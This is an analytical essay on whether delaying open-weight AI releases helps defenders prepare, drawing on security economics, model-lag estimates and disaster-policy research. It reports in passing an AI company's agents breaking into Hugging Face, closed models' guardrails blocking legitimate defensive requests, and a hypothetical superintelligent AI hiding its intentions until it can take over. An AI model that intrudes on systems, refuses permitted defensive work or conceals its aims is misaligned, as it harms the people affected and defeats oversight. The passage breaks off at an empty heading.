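# The objection that defenses improve only after dangerous AI capabilities circulate

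## What the objection claims and which decision it bears on

A trained AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. A model has open weights when anyone can download, run and modify them. Withholding means not publishing the weights. A developer that withholds them can keep them on its own servers and may still sell the public access to the model through a service it monitors.

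The choice matters most when a developer discovers a problem late. With a monitored service, it can watch for misuse, ban a user, tighten a filter or take the model down. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that publishing a model ends these options because copies move to private machines where nobody can monitor them, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. Licence terms help little, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open models although the licence forbade it.

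Nobody can recall open weights once they are published, so some people propose a readiness condition, under which a developer may publish them only once stated defenses against misuse are in place. Sam Marks (2023) gave an early and clear version in *Thoughts on open source AI*, though he said he endorsed it only about 50%. In his scheme, evaluators first test a model for serious new harms, using every tool its future users would have, including the ability to retrain it, and disclose what they find. The developer then works with the people affected and publishes only when society could cope with everyone having the model. For example, if the model writes targeted phishing emails as well as an expert, a free and very reliable phishing detector must be widely available first. If it can guide a layperson through making a new pathogen, DNA synthesis companies that do not screen their orders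 must first start screening or shut down. The developer may publish a model immediately if it poses no significant new harms, which Marks thought was true of Meta's Llama 2, but may never publish one that has a catastrophic use and no conceivable defense.

Marks borrowed the idea from cryptography, where the finder of a flaw tells the affected parties, gives them a fixed time to repair it, and then publishes. When Google broke SHA-1, a widely used hash function, it allowed 90 days. The deadline gives the affected parties a reason to act. Marks removed it because he thought a model that could cause a catastrophe should not be released merely because a deadline had passed. He acknowledged that other parties would then have less reason to harden their systems and could "drag their feet forever", and he suggested that governments fine those that delayed. A commenter on the post expected that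 by default nobody would do the hardening or certify that it was complete.

### The argument in steps

The objection turns that admitted weakness into a general case against waiting. It runs as follows.

1. Before a capability circulates, which means before anyone, attackers included, can obtain and use it without the developer's permission, defenders have little incentive to prepare. Protection costs money now, and the losses it would prevent have not begun. (Böhme and Moore have modelled why a firm may do better to wait and see where attackers strike.)
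2. Defenders also lack data. A filter for AI-written phishing has to learn from examples, and few exist while the capable model sits behind a monitored service.
3. They have no concrete threat to design against, or to show to whoever controls the budget.
4. So serious defensive work starts when the weights come out.
5. So a developer that withholds for a year puts off the defense by a year as well, and the attackers who eventually get the model find their targets as unprepared as before.

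Steps 1 to 3 are claims about how people and institutions behave, and they could easily hold for email filtering but fail for vaccines. Step 4 also requires that only circulation can supply the missing incentive, data and threat. Marks's fines would be another source of incentive, and a developer's own test attacks might be another source of data. Most of the disagreement is about whether substitutes like these work, and how well.

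This argument is separate from the broader case for openness. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), which makes that broader case, argues that restrictions rest on speculative risks and leave everyone renting AI from a handful of companies. It proposes openness by default, with defenses built alongside, as societies wrote fire codes while they used fire. Someone who accepts all of that may still think that defenders make good use of a delay, and steps 1 to 5 could lead even someone who greatly fears open weights to conclude that waiting gains nothing.

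The objection bears on a fairly narrow decision, which is whether to publish a capable model's weights now or delay so that defenders can use the time to prepare. It doesn't bear on whether to offer the model through a monitored service. It also doesn't help decide whether to release a model whose misuse no defense could stop, because the case for withholding such a model doesn't depend on defenders preparing.

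### Existence, demonstration, circulation, attack

Much of the argument over timing comes from treating four separate events as one. A capability first exists, perhaps only inside one company. Someone may then demonstrate it by giving defenders or the public credible evidence of it without giving everyone the capability itself. It may also circulate, and an attacker may use it.

These can come far apart, and not always in that order. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed since it began testing, and international warnings followed. That was a demonstration, and the weights stayed private. Google's announcement about SHA-1 was another: it published proof that the attack worked and left out the detail that others would have needed to repeat it immediately. An attack can also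 come before circulation. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, in July 2026, and the company had to defend itself against a system whose weights no outsider held. (It did so partly with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.)

The objection depends on which event prompts defenders to act. If a demonstration is enough, the objection fails, because a developer can demonstrate a capability while withholding the weights. If only an actual attack is enough, publishing the weights doesn't prompt defensive work either, since that work begins only after the first attack. The objection therefore supports early release only if circulation in particular prompts defenders to act, either directly or by leading to attacks small enough to learn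 from. The three premises don't obviously point to the same event. It seems a demonstration could provide a concrete threat, whereas the data premise seems to require real attacks, or at least realistic imitations of them.

### The arithmetic of delay

Someone making this claim might also mean that no defenses develop before dangerous capabilities circulate, that most don't, or only that they develop more slowly before then. One good counterexample refutes the first version. The second requires a count, or at least a fair sample, of cases. The third is close to common sense, since people prepare more slowly for a threat they have not met, but it is much too weak to show that withholding is pointless.

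A little arithmetic makes the gap visible. Let L be the months of full-speed defensive work that a capability calls for, and T the months by which withholding delays circulation. Let p be the preparation rate, the pace of defensive work before release as a share of its pace afterwards. The exposed period, during which the capability circulates and the defenses are incomplete, is then

exposed period = L − pT, and never less than zero.

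Suppose, for illustration, that the defenses need 12 months of work and the delay is 6 months, counting from the month when the developer could have published.

| Case | Weights circulate from | Defenses complete at | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | month 0 | month 12 | 12 months |
| Delay, p = 0 | month 6 | month 18 | 12 months |
| Delay, p = 0.5 | month 6 | month 15 | 9 months |
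| Delay, p = 1 | month 6 | month 12 | 6 months |

The objection is the claim that p is about zero. If p is exactly zero, a six-month delay moves the exposed period six months later without shortening it. That still helps somewhat, because nobody suffers the attacks during the first six months, and total exposure is lower over any fixed period that ends before month 18. But everyone who would have used the open model for good purposes also waits six months. And the later period may be more or less dangerous than the original one. Marks worried that a model could be harmless at release and become dangerous a few months later, when combined with a stronger proprietary system released in the meantime. A later release gives attackers better tools to combine with the model from the first day, but it gives defenders better tools too.

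The formula is crude in other ways. It counts a half-built defense as no defense. It uses one L for all of society, although a browser maker can ship a repair to its users far sooner than a hospital can replace old equipment. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, who opposes open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, as saying that a ransomware crew changes tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The value of p also varies with what defenders can get hold of during the delay. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that when Hugging Face was under attack, it first asked closed frontier models for help, and their guardrails blocked the requests. A monitored service that turns away people doing defensive work will hold p down, whatever its developer intended.

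Still, the formula shows that the objection is much stronger against a readiness condition than against a fixed delay. Under a readiness condition, the developer waits until the exposed period is zero, so T has to reach L divided by p. If the work takes 12 months, the wait is 12 months at p = 1, 24 months at p = 0.5 and ten years at p = 0.1. As p approaches zero, the wait grows without limit. Marks partly expected this. He guessed that models might become catastrophically dangerous before anyone could patch the weaknesses in question, in which case his protocol would amount to an indirect ban.

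*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread from July 2024, changes this part of Marks's idea. It proposes a delay of fixed length, arguing that an open-ended process would be slowed by bureaucracy and special interests. It also suggests letting people build the model into their defenses before the weights are released, perhaps through a monitored service. This early access is an attempt to raise p, and if the objection is even partly right, a month of higher p is worth more than another month of T.

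### How long withholding lasts in practice

Leading closed developers generally do not publish their best weights at all, so one might think T is unlimited. It isn't, because a capability begins to circulate as soon as any developer, anywhere, publishes a model that has it. What bounds T is the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones. (Helen Toner's term "adaptation buffer" covers roughly this interval, from a capability's first appearance at the frontier to its wide availability.)

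In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date when the closed frontier was not significantly better, judged by an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag is six months on a stricter test, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than that of the closed model it is catching. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

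In July 2026, AISI found that open models lagged closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as closed models from February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step without help. On one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats that comparison as the weaker evidence. It also cautions that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jumps of April 2026.

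Later measurements are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, then the top open model on its cyber index, matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. The gap has not necessarily widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. The newest figures for general ability show a shorter lag. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives numbers up to December 2026 from a tracker kept by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, in which most major open models were 2 to 6 months behind on release and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. These numbers should be treated with some care because they come from a Japanese aggregator's summary.

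General benchmark scores are a poor guide to dangerous capabilities, though. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But when the British and American government institutes jointly tested it on offensive hacking, it trailed those models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

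The usable delay may be somewhat longer than these figures. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so a capability can exist for a while before the measured lag begins. And someone who has a model's weights may not be able to run it. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a recommended setup of 64 or more accelerator chips. These requirements prevent a lone attacker from running the model on a desktop, but they would not stop a state, or a gang that can rent the hardware.

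Even allowing for all this, the delay is well short of what the early proposals assumed. Marks illustrated his plan with open models two years behind, and the 2024 thread described a lag of a year or two as the status quo. If the delay in the illustration is 4 or 7 months instead of 6, with the same 12 months of work, the exposed period is 8 or 5 months at p = 1, and 10 or 8.5 months at p = 0.5. So a single company that adopted a readiness condition would probably see the capability in circulation before defenders had met the condition, however hard they worked. The company could still choose not to publish first. But keeping the capability out of circulation until defenses were complete would require every other capable developer to wait too, and the strongest open models now come almost entirely from China.

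## Why firms wait for attacks before they spend on security

Economists who study computer security have argued since 2003 that a firm may be making a sound financial decision when it leaves a known weakness open until somebody exploits it. Their argument is the best support for the demand-pull account, the view that firms spend little on defense until attacks or visible threats prompt them to. It would explain the objection's first premise without assuming that anyone is careless, lazy or foolish.

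### The value of putting it off

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn made the wait-and-see argument in 2003, borrowing from the theory of investment. A firm that can postpone a purchase holds something like a financial option, because it can buy later, when it knows more, or not buy at all. The option is worth more when the payoff is uncertain and the firm cannot get its money back. Security spending often meets both conditions, since its benefit is a loss that never happens, which nobody can observe, and purchases such as a consultant's time cannot be resold.

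In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) retell the example of a company with $1 million of uncommitted money in its security budget. The security chief wants to hire a consulting firm that charges a nonrefundable $1 million for the year or any part of it. The consultants would prevent breaches that cost either $40,000 or $200,000 a month. The two figures are equally likely, and after one month the company will know which is right.

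If the company hires at once, it expects to save $120,000 a month for 12 months, or $1.44 million, which leaves $440,000 after the fee. If it waits a month, it can first see whether the losses are small or large. If they are small, the remaining 11 months of savings would come to $440,000, less than the fee, so it never hires. If they are large, it hires, saves $2.2 million and keeps $1.2 million after the fee. The two outcomes are equally likely, so waiting is worth $600,000 on average, $160,000 more than hiring at once. The finance chief therefore refuses the request, even though hiring immediately would have saved money on average.

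The $160,000 advantage of waiting comes from comparing two possible mistakes. If the threat is severe, waiting costs the company $200,000 in the first month. If the threat is mild, hiring at once wastes $520,000, which is the fee minus a year of small savings. Each case has a probability of one half, so waiting is better on average by half the difference. If the first month of a severe threat cost more than $520,000, the company should hire immediately. Waiting therefore makes sense only when the first loss is small compared with the cost of defending against the wrong thing, and this reasoning does not cover losses too large to learn from.

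The 2015 report adds a second way to learn. The company now belongs to a group of similar firms that tell each other about their breaches, and from their reports it can judge correctly, 85% of the time, whether its own losses will be large or small. When the reports are alarming, the company hires at once, because hiring is worth $1.112 million on average and waiting is worth $1.02 million. When they are reassuring, it waits, which is worth $180,000. The average over both cases is $646,000, compared with $600,000 if the company waits regardless of the reports. Using the reports is better than always waiting only if the company's judgment is right more than 72% of the time.

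So the company in the second version buys its defense before it has been breached itself, but after someone else has. A defender of the demand-pull account could fairly point out that when nobody has yet misused a capability, there are no breaches at other companies to learn from. But the arithmetic requires only a signal that is accurate enough, and the result would be the same if that signal came from a test.

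### The weakest link, over and over

In Gordon's example, the threat doesn't change while the company waits to find out how bad it is. Real attackers choose where to attack, and they try elsewhere when a defense blocks them. Böhme and Moore (2010) summarised a model, first presented in 2009 as "The Iterated Weakest Link", that includes such an attacker.

A firm faces n possible threats. For each threat it can buy a defense at a known price. The attacker needs only one way in and always takes the cheapest one still open, provided it pays. The attacker knows exactly what each route costs. The firm has only an estimate, so it may be wrong about which route is the weakest link. Play then goes in rounds:

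1. The firm decides which defenses to hold.
2. The attacker uses the cheapest open route, or gives up if none is profitable.
3. The firm sees where the attack came and can close that route in the next round.

British banks had a similar experience with payment cards. When they replaced signatures with chips and PINs, they correctly expected fraud in shops to fall. They didn't foresee how quickly fraudsters would move to foreign cash machines, which lacked the new protection, and to purchases where nobody presents a card. Many banks then began issuing devices that check PINs for online payments.

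A single business, say a music store, can illustrate the model's numbers, which are all in thousands of dollars. The store has an asset worth 1,000 that earns 5%, or 50, each round. A successful attack costs the store 25, and the attacker gains the same amount. The cheapest of the 25 threats costs the attacker 15 to carry out, and each one after that costs 1 more than the last.

Suppose first that the store knows this ranking for certain. The eleventh threat costs the attacker 25, which is also what an attack brings in, and in the model the attacker still attacks when it only breaks even. The twelfth costs 26, so the attacker won't use it. If the store blocks only the first ten, the attacker uses the eleventh, and the store loses 25 on top of what it paid for the ten defenses. Partial protection is therefore worse than none, and the store should buy either 11 defenses or zero. Buying 11 costs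 16.5 a round and leaves the store with 50 − 16.5 = 33.5, compared with 50 − 25 = 25 if it buys none. It therefore buys all 11 in advance, and nobody attacks it. Spending 16.5 to avoid a loss of 25 is a return of 51.5%.

Böhme and Moore then made the store unsure of the attacker's costs. They drew the true costs from a bell curve centered on the expected costs and varied the curve's width, s. They also compared a store that must choose its defenses once with a store that can add more after each round.

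| Uncertainty (s) | One chance: defenses bought | One chance: rounds with an attack | Repeated chances: defenses bought in advance | Repeated chances: rounds with an attack | Repeated chances: return on security spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

A store with only one chance to buy defenses buys a twelfth to be safe when it is slightly uncertain. When it is very uncertain, it can't tell which threats to block, and blocking enough of them would cost more than the attacks do, so it buys no defenses and takes a loss every round.

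A store with repeated chances cuts the defenses it puts in place before any attack from 11 to 9 as soon as there is some doubt. This is probably because the tenth and eleventh threats are barely worth the attacker's trouble even on the store's own estimate, and may truly cost more than the attacker can afford. One defense costs about 1.5 a round on average, so in 17 rounds an unneeded one costs as much as a successful attack. The store does better to leave the doubtful threats undefended until attacks show which ones matter. It suffers more attacks than the store with one chance (6.1% of rounds against 2.4%) but gets a much better return on its security spending (52.8% against 31.2%).

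One would expect a steady run of breaches even at well-managed firms, and the more uncertain the threat, the less security they buy in advance. This is good support for the objection, because a new AI capability presumably raises the uncertainty. When a firm hears of a model that is very good at hacking, it doesn't know whether the easiest way in will now be a forged email from the chief executive or a flaw in its old payroll server.

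But the same table also gives evidence against the objection. Even at the highest uncertainty, a store that can react later buys three defenses in advance, so the model doesn't support the claim that preparation before attacks is about zero. At s = 4, a store with only one chance to buy defenses buys none, while a store that can add more later buys seven before the first attack. Being able to react makes advance defense more attractive because the store can correct a wrong guess.

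The store waits because it is unsure how the threats rank. If something reduced s from 4 to 1, the store would raise its advance defenses from seven to nine, and the share of rounds with an attack would fall from 15.7% to 6.1%. An attack is one way to learn the ranking, but the model doesn't require it to be the only way. The demand-pull account therefore needs the further claim that defenders could not learn enough from any cheaper source. Böhme and Moore suggested that policymakers could use the model to predict where uncertainty will hold back advance spending.

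The model also leaves out two things that matter a great deal for AI. The first is the time needed to build a defense. In the model, each defense already exists at a known price, and the store has it in place by the next round. A firm facing a new kind of attack may have to wait for somebody to invent the defense. If closing one gap took 12 rounds, the store would lose 300 while it waited, nearly a third of the value of its asset, instead of the 25 it loses in the model. Long lead times therefore weaken the case for waiting, and they are also what makes a readiness condition slow to satisfy.

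(Large upfront costs are a harder case. In the wait-and-see argument, money that a firm cannot recover is a reason to hold off. When Böhme and Moore added such sunk costs to their model, a moderately uncertain firm bought more protection in advance. So one can't say in general whether expensive, permanent defenses are the ones firms postpone.)

Böhme and Moore also left out losses to anyone other than the firm. They warned that waiting may be right for the firm and still bad for the public, in which case government may have to step in. The Conficker worm shows how far the two interests can differ. At its peak in early 2009 it had infected between 9 and 15 million computers, according to Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams in *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*. It did little harm to the infected machines but used them, mostly in idle hours, to attack other people's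 systems. Many of the machines were in call centres and large offices, for which removing the worm cost more than leaving it in place. Almost four years after its release, 1.7 million machines still had it.

In this case, a real attack that was underway and widely known did not prompt the defense, which is a problem for the demand-pull account. If the losses fall on someone other than whoever controls the security budget, circulating a capability won't increase spending either. Pym and his co-authors argue from such cases for a mandatory minimum of protection.

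### How well can a defender do by only reacting?

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves that, under certain conditions, waiting for attacks does not leave a firm badly protected compared with one that plans ahead. This is the strongest theoretical backing for reactive defense, in which a defender chooses or improves its protection in response to attacks it has already seen.

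The model represents the system as a map of points joined by arrows, called edges. Each point is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step the attacker can take from one state to another. An attack is a path along the edges, and the attacker collects a reward at each point on it. The defender has a fixed budget B to divide among the edges. Each edge e has an attack surface w(e), which measures how hard it is to defend. If the defender spends d(e) on an edge, the attacker pays d(e)/w(e) to cross it. The attacker's profit is the total reward minus the total cost, and the return on attack is the total reward divided by the total cost.

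A small example shows why it matters how a company divides its security budget. An attacker has to take over the company's web server to reach its database, which holds the larger reward. If the company spends half the budget on each, the attacker gains no more than the attack costs. If it spends everything on the web server, the attacker goes through to the database and gains five times the cost of the attack. If it spends everything on the database, the attacker takes the web server at no cost.

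The reactive defender in the theorem starts out knowing none of this. It doesn't know which edges exist or what the attacker wants. After each attack it learns the path the attacker used, and it moves some of its budget onto the edges of that path, more where the edge is easy to defend. It keeps a running count of every edge's past use so that it doesn't lurch after the latest incident. Barth and colleagues compared it with a defender who knows the whole map in advance and picks the best possible division of the budget, but then has to stick to it. After T attacks on a system with |E| edges, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds the average profit against that well-informed rival by at most

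B × √(ln|E| / 2T) + B × (ln|E| + m) / T,

where m is the average of 1/w over all the edges. Both terms shrink toward zero as T grows. This holds for any sequence of attacks, including those of an attacker who sees each round's defense before choosing a path.

The speed at which the bound shrinks matters for the argument. In a system with 100 edges, each with an attack surface of 1, the bound after 10 attacks is slightly more than B. The gap could never have exceeded B in such a system, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that point. The bound falls to about 21% of B after 100 attacks and about 5% after 1,000. The guarantee for the return on attack takes longer. If the system also has a single point of entry, it takes about 1,560 attacks before the proof ensures that the attacker's return is at most double what it would be against the informed rival, and about 47,000 to bring it within 10%.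 These are worst-case figures, and a reactive defender may well learn faster against an ordinary criminal. But they suggest that the result best fits settings like card fraud or spam, where a defender sees thousands of attempts.

Reacting to attacks can also work better than planning for them. Suppose a system has 20 separate targets that look alike from outside, and everything of value is in one of them. A defender who has to plan in advance without knowing which one can only spread the budget evenly, and the attacker then gets 20 times the return they would get against an informed defender. A reactive defender finds the valuable target by watching where the attacker goes. Barth and colleagues give a more everyday example. If a software company discovers five equally serious flaws in its product, a planner would work on all five, while a reactive company could concentrate on the one that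 criminals are using.

The theorem mainly assumes that the defender can see the attacks, that it can move its budget around without penalty, and that no single attack is catastrophic. Barth and colleagues wrote that reactive defense is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no next round in which to use what it learned. The informed rival is also limited, since it can't change its plan. Barth and colleagues extended the result to a rival who may revise the plan a fixed number of times, but not to one who learns as freely as the reactive defender.

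This defender has the whole budget B from the start, and only its division among the edges depends on attacks. On the demand-pull account, by contrast, the money itself doesn't appear until something goes wrong. So the theorem doesn't cover a firm that has no security team or an agency that has no funds. The practical advice at the end of the paper is to install monitoring tools that detect attacks and to build a testing lab that can get repairs out quickly, both of which a firm has to pay for beforehand. Firms could make these purchases while a developer withholds a model, even if nobody yet knew what the attacks would look like.

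### What moves real budgets

The models show that waiting can be rational. The evidence on whether firms actually wait, and on what makes them stop waiting, varies in quality.

Gordon and colleagues studied Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, which had all suffered large public breaches, and concluded that firms raise their security spending immediately and substantially after such a breach. Target discovered its breach in December 2013. In its next annual report, it announced it would speed up an investment of about $100 million to put chips in its store cards and card readers.

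The details support the demand-pull account less well than the conclusion does. Target had already planned to spend the $100 million, and the breach brought the spending forward. Its finance chief told a Senate hearing that the company had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in security in the years before the breach. Target's preparation rate was therefore well above zero before the breach raised it. Because the researchers picked companies that had been breached, the four cases can't show how much other firms spend without that push.

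The same team also surveyed executives and found that the share of a firm's technology budget spent on security varied with whether it had recently had a major breach, how large it was, and whether it treated security as part of its internal financial controls. The executives favoured cost sharing, grants and tax breaks as government incentives to spend more, and showed little interest in help with information sharing. This is in tension with the team's own example, in which shared information prompts the spending, though a government programme to encourage sharing may provide much less reliable information than the example's signal, which is right 85% of the time.

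Older evidence suggests that security spending spikes after attacks. A series of destructive viruses from August 2003 had a major effect on which security products firms installed, according to Avasant's *Regulatory Issues Drive Long-Term Security Strategies, While Recent Incidents Spike Spending*. Firms' long-term plans followed regulation, as the title indicates.

Recent figures show that a general sense of danger can do little to raise security budgets. These budgets grew by an average of 4% in 2025, down from 8% in 2024 and the slowest rate in five years (Hildreth, 2025, *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report*). Threats were increasing at the time, but the report links the slowdown to unsettled markets, tariffs, inflation and interest rates. Only 47% of security chiefs got any increase, down from 62% the year before, and 39% had flat budgets (Infosecurity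 Magazine, *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years*). Steve Martano of IANS said in BetaNews' *Cybersecurity budget growth hits a five-year low* that most companies rank cyber attacks among their top five business risks, yet most security chiefs don't get budget increases to match the work they are given.

Other surveys contradict this. In KPMG's *Is a Cybersecurity Boom on the Horizon* (2025), 98% of more than 300 senior executives and security leaders said their budgets had risen in the previous 12 months, and 99% planned further increases over the next two to three years. KPMG attributes the increases to AI-driven threats. The 47% and 98% figures cover roughly the same year, so they are hard to reconcile unless the two groups of firms were very different or the respondents understood the question differently. KPMG sells security advice, which is a reason to lean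 toward the lower figure.

*AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) describes a survey of 750 decision-makers by the security vendor Exabeam. Of those surveyed, 95% planned to raise security budgets in 2026. They named AI as the main reason for the increase, but also as the first item they would cut if money became tight. Firms may find it easier to reverse security spending prompted by accounts of a threat than spending prompted by a loss.

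The most direct test of whether firms need an attack before they spend more on security comes from a yearly study of data breaches, which IBM sponsors and the Ponemon Institute conducts. The 2026 edition covered 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and 64% of them said they planned to spend more on security as a result. Ponemon went back to 456 of them in May 2026, and 85% planned to increase spending after learning what frontier AI models could do in cyber attacks, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*. IBM concluded that organisations are beginning to invest in response to emerging threats, without waiting for an incident.

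The follow-up came a month after the April demonstrations by Anthropic and OpenAI. If IBM's reading is right, the demonstrations did more to make firms spend on security than an actual breach had, and the capability didn't need to circulate first.

It is too early to rely heavily on that reading. The 85% figure reflects plans to spend, and IBM, which sells security products, has an interest in those plans. More importantly, every organisation in the follow-up had already been breached. Cybersecurity Dive describes the 85% as the share of breached organisations that plan to spend more on security tools and governance. These organisations heard the news about AI just after an attack, and some may have been reacting to both. Testing the demand-pull account would require comparing them with firms that heard the same news but had never been breached.

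Neither trigger prompts every firm to act. In the global version of the report, IBM (2026) found that a quarter of malicious breaches involved AI, 56% more than the year before, and that these breaches cost an average of $6 million each. Companies that used AI and automation in their own security work had breach costs almost $2 million lower, though they may well be better run in other ways too. All the organisations studied had been breached, yet a quarter still hadn't adopted those tools.

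## Why governments and the public act after disasters

A firm can decide by itself to spend money on a threat it hasn't met, but a government has to persuade voters and legislators to accept the cost. The political version of the objection holds that governments will usually fail to do this until somebody has been hurt. Scott Alexander made this argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. A month earlier, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, had signed an open letter in favour of open weights. Some supporters suspected AI safety advocates of organising the opposition. Alexander, who considers himself one of those advocates, explained why he was neutral.

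### Which dangers can wait for a first sign

Alexander argues from September 11, COVID and the July attack on Hugging Face that the public hates preparing for threats but eagerly reacts to them, often too strongly. He thinks campaigning for early action therefore uses up a lot of political capital and mostly fails, so advocates should attempt it only when "waiting until the first foreshock would be too late". For other dangers, they should say honestly what they expect to happen and let governments act after the first small disaster.

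His example of a danger that requires preparation in advance is a takeover by a superintelligent AI. Such a system would hide its intentions until it was confident of winning, so there would be no small early attack to alert anyone. The research needed to guard against it could also take years.

He puts hacking with open-weight models in the other category. Criminals already hack hundreds of people every day. With better tools, they might do billions of dollars of damage, after which he expects governments to panic and ban open-weight AI. Or defenders might use AI to hold the criminals off, and no ban would be needed. He thinks governments would step in long before the internet became unusable.

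Bioterrorism worries him more, but he tentatively puts it in the same category as hacking. Most bioterrorists are incompetent. On Wikipedia's list of incidents, the median attack by a non-state group killed nobody. Most of the classic agents also don't scale up to mass casualties. His main reason is that AI's help to attackers will grow gradually. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, so an attack that would have killed one person will kill two, and he thinks those two deaths would be enough to bring about a ban.

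Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. As an invented example, suppose this interval lasts a year and AI-assisted attempts come at random. If there is one attempt every five years on average, the chance that the year passes without a warning attack is 82%. At one attempt a year it is 37%, and at two a year it is 14%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would make a warning attack more likely. He also argues that hacking alone will get people's attention.

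A ban can't recall weights that are already public, so relying on one after the first attack works only if society can live indefinitely with whatever model is in circulation by then. That may be true of a hacking model, since software companies can repair the flaws it finds. It is much less clear that society could live with a model that helps with biological weapons.

Alexander's argument also isn't enough to support the objection. He expects governments to react with restrictions, whereas the objection is about defenses such as better filters and repaired software. He argues that fighting publication is a poor use of political capital, not that publishing weights sooner would leave anyone better protected. His argument counts against lobbying for a law on open weights, but it has little bearing on what a company should do with its own model, because a company doesn't need voters' permission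 to keep its weights private.

### What voters reward

Alexander supports his premise with three famous cases, and famous cases are the ones in which people reacted strongly. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested a similar premise on ordinary disasters. For nearly every US county, they separated federal spending on disaster relief from spending on preparedness, which includes flood control and emergency training, and compared both with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Following each county over time let them see whether the president's party did better there after spending had risen.

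When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person over the three years before an election, the incumbent party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Even at the top of the estimate's 95% range, an increase in preparedness spending would win less than a sixth as many votes as a similar percentage increase in relief.

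Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and an extra dollar would probably prevent less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

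This is good evidence for Alexander's premise that the public doesn't reward preparation, but weaker evidence for his premise that it rewards reaction. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Money for clearing debris or repairing public buildings won no detectable votes, although it was just as much a reaction to the disaster. Voters may therefore have been rewarding the payments they received, and a government that pays for safer software after an AI-assisted attack might get no more credit from them than one that did so beforehand.

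They also found that after ordinary floods and storms, relief spending rose with the damage a county had suffered, but preparedness spending did not rise detectably. This was true even though federal policy directed some preparedness money to recently hit places until 1995. The result counts against the view that disasters produce defenses.

A very prominent disaster can do more. In January 2005, experts called the weak levees of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", and little happened. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, and the measure passed easily even in counties that would benefit little. Like the company in Gordon's second example, which learned from breaches at similar firms, these voters acted before their own levees failed but only after levees had failed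 elsewhere.

In New Orleans itself, the concern didn't last. Late in 2006, 30% of residents named levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question was narrower, which exaggerates the fall but probably doesn't explain all of it. Something similar had happened after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began a project to improve the city's levees that was due to finish in 1978, but the date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still incomplete when Katrina hit in 2005.

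Voters' indifference to preparation could change, though. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for a highly visible local preparation programme. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the chosen counties may have differed in other ways. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study that traced voters' opposition to preparedness to missing or mistaken information about its advantages over relief. Lack of personal experience with disasters did not seem to be the cause. If that is right, a government could win support for preparation by explaining its advantages better, without waiting for a disaster.

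### How long the alarm lasts

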